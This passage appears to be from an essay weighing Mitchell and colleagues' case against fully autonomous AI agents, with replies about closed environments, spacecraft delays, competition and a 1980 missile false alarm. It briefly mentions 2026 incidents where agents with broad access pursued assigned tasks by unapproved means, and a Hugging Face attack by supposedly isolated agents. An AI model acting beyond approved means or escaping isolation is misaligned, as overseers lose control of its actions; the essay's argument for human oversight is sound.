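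The definition also leaves out both questions in the grid. In the sample code for the top level, the agent starts from a user's request, so even a fully autonomous agent may be pursuing a goal that someone gave it. A factory robot with a fixed program can set its own goals and act without approval, but it writes no code and ranks low on the scale. The incidents of 2026 also began with tasks that people had assigned. The danger came from agents with broad access pursuing those tasks by unapproved means, which a ban on self-set goals would not have addressed.

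Supporters of full autonomy argue that building complete agents could teach us about human intelligence, or that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality. Others expect AGI to help with problems such as hunger and climate change, and some think AGI would be fully autonomous by nature. Mitchell and colleagues answer that if anyone does build AGI, people should keep some control over it. That is a sensible reply to the argument from benefits, because a cure for a disease is just as useful if someone approved the research plan. Their condition would be impossible to meet if AGI were fully autonomous by nature, but that claim seems weak, because a system's ability to do most kinds of work doesn't determine whether it needs approval before acting.

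Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but suggest two exceptions. One is work so complex that the user's involvement would introduce errors. This is possible, but someone would have to show it for the task in question, and an off switch has little downside even then. The other is a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world. The attack on Hugging Face makes this exception look less safe, since the agents in that test were also supposedly isolated.

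NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft because signals from Earth would arrive too late to deal with urgent problems. Such delays are a good reason not to require approval at the moment of acting, but they don't require full autonomy in the sense Mitchell and colleagues oppose. Engineers can give a standing authorization by fixing the mission's goals and limits before launch.

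Competition is a more practical obstacle. *Superintelligence 15* notes that closely supervised AI may be too slow or expensive to compete with AI that acts alone, especially if the supervision mostly guards against unlikely disasters. A company that kept people in control could lose business to one that didn't. This suggests that voluntary restraint by a few developers won't be enough and that a rule would have to bind their competitors too, though it doesn't show that full autonomy is safe.

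Mitchell and colleagues end with a false alarm from 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the mistake. The story supports keeping a person in charge of such a decision, but those people had a second source of information and enough time to consult it, both of which the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado lacked.
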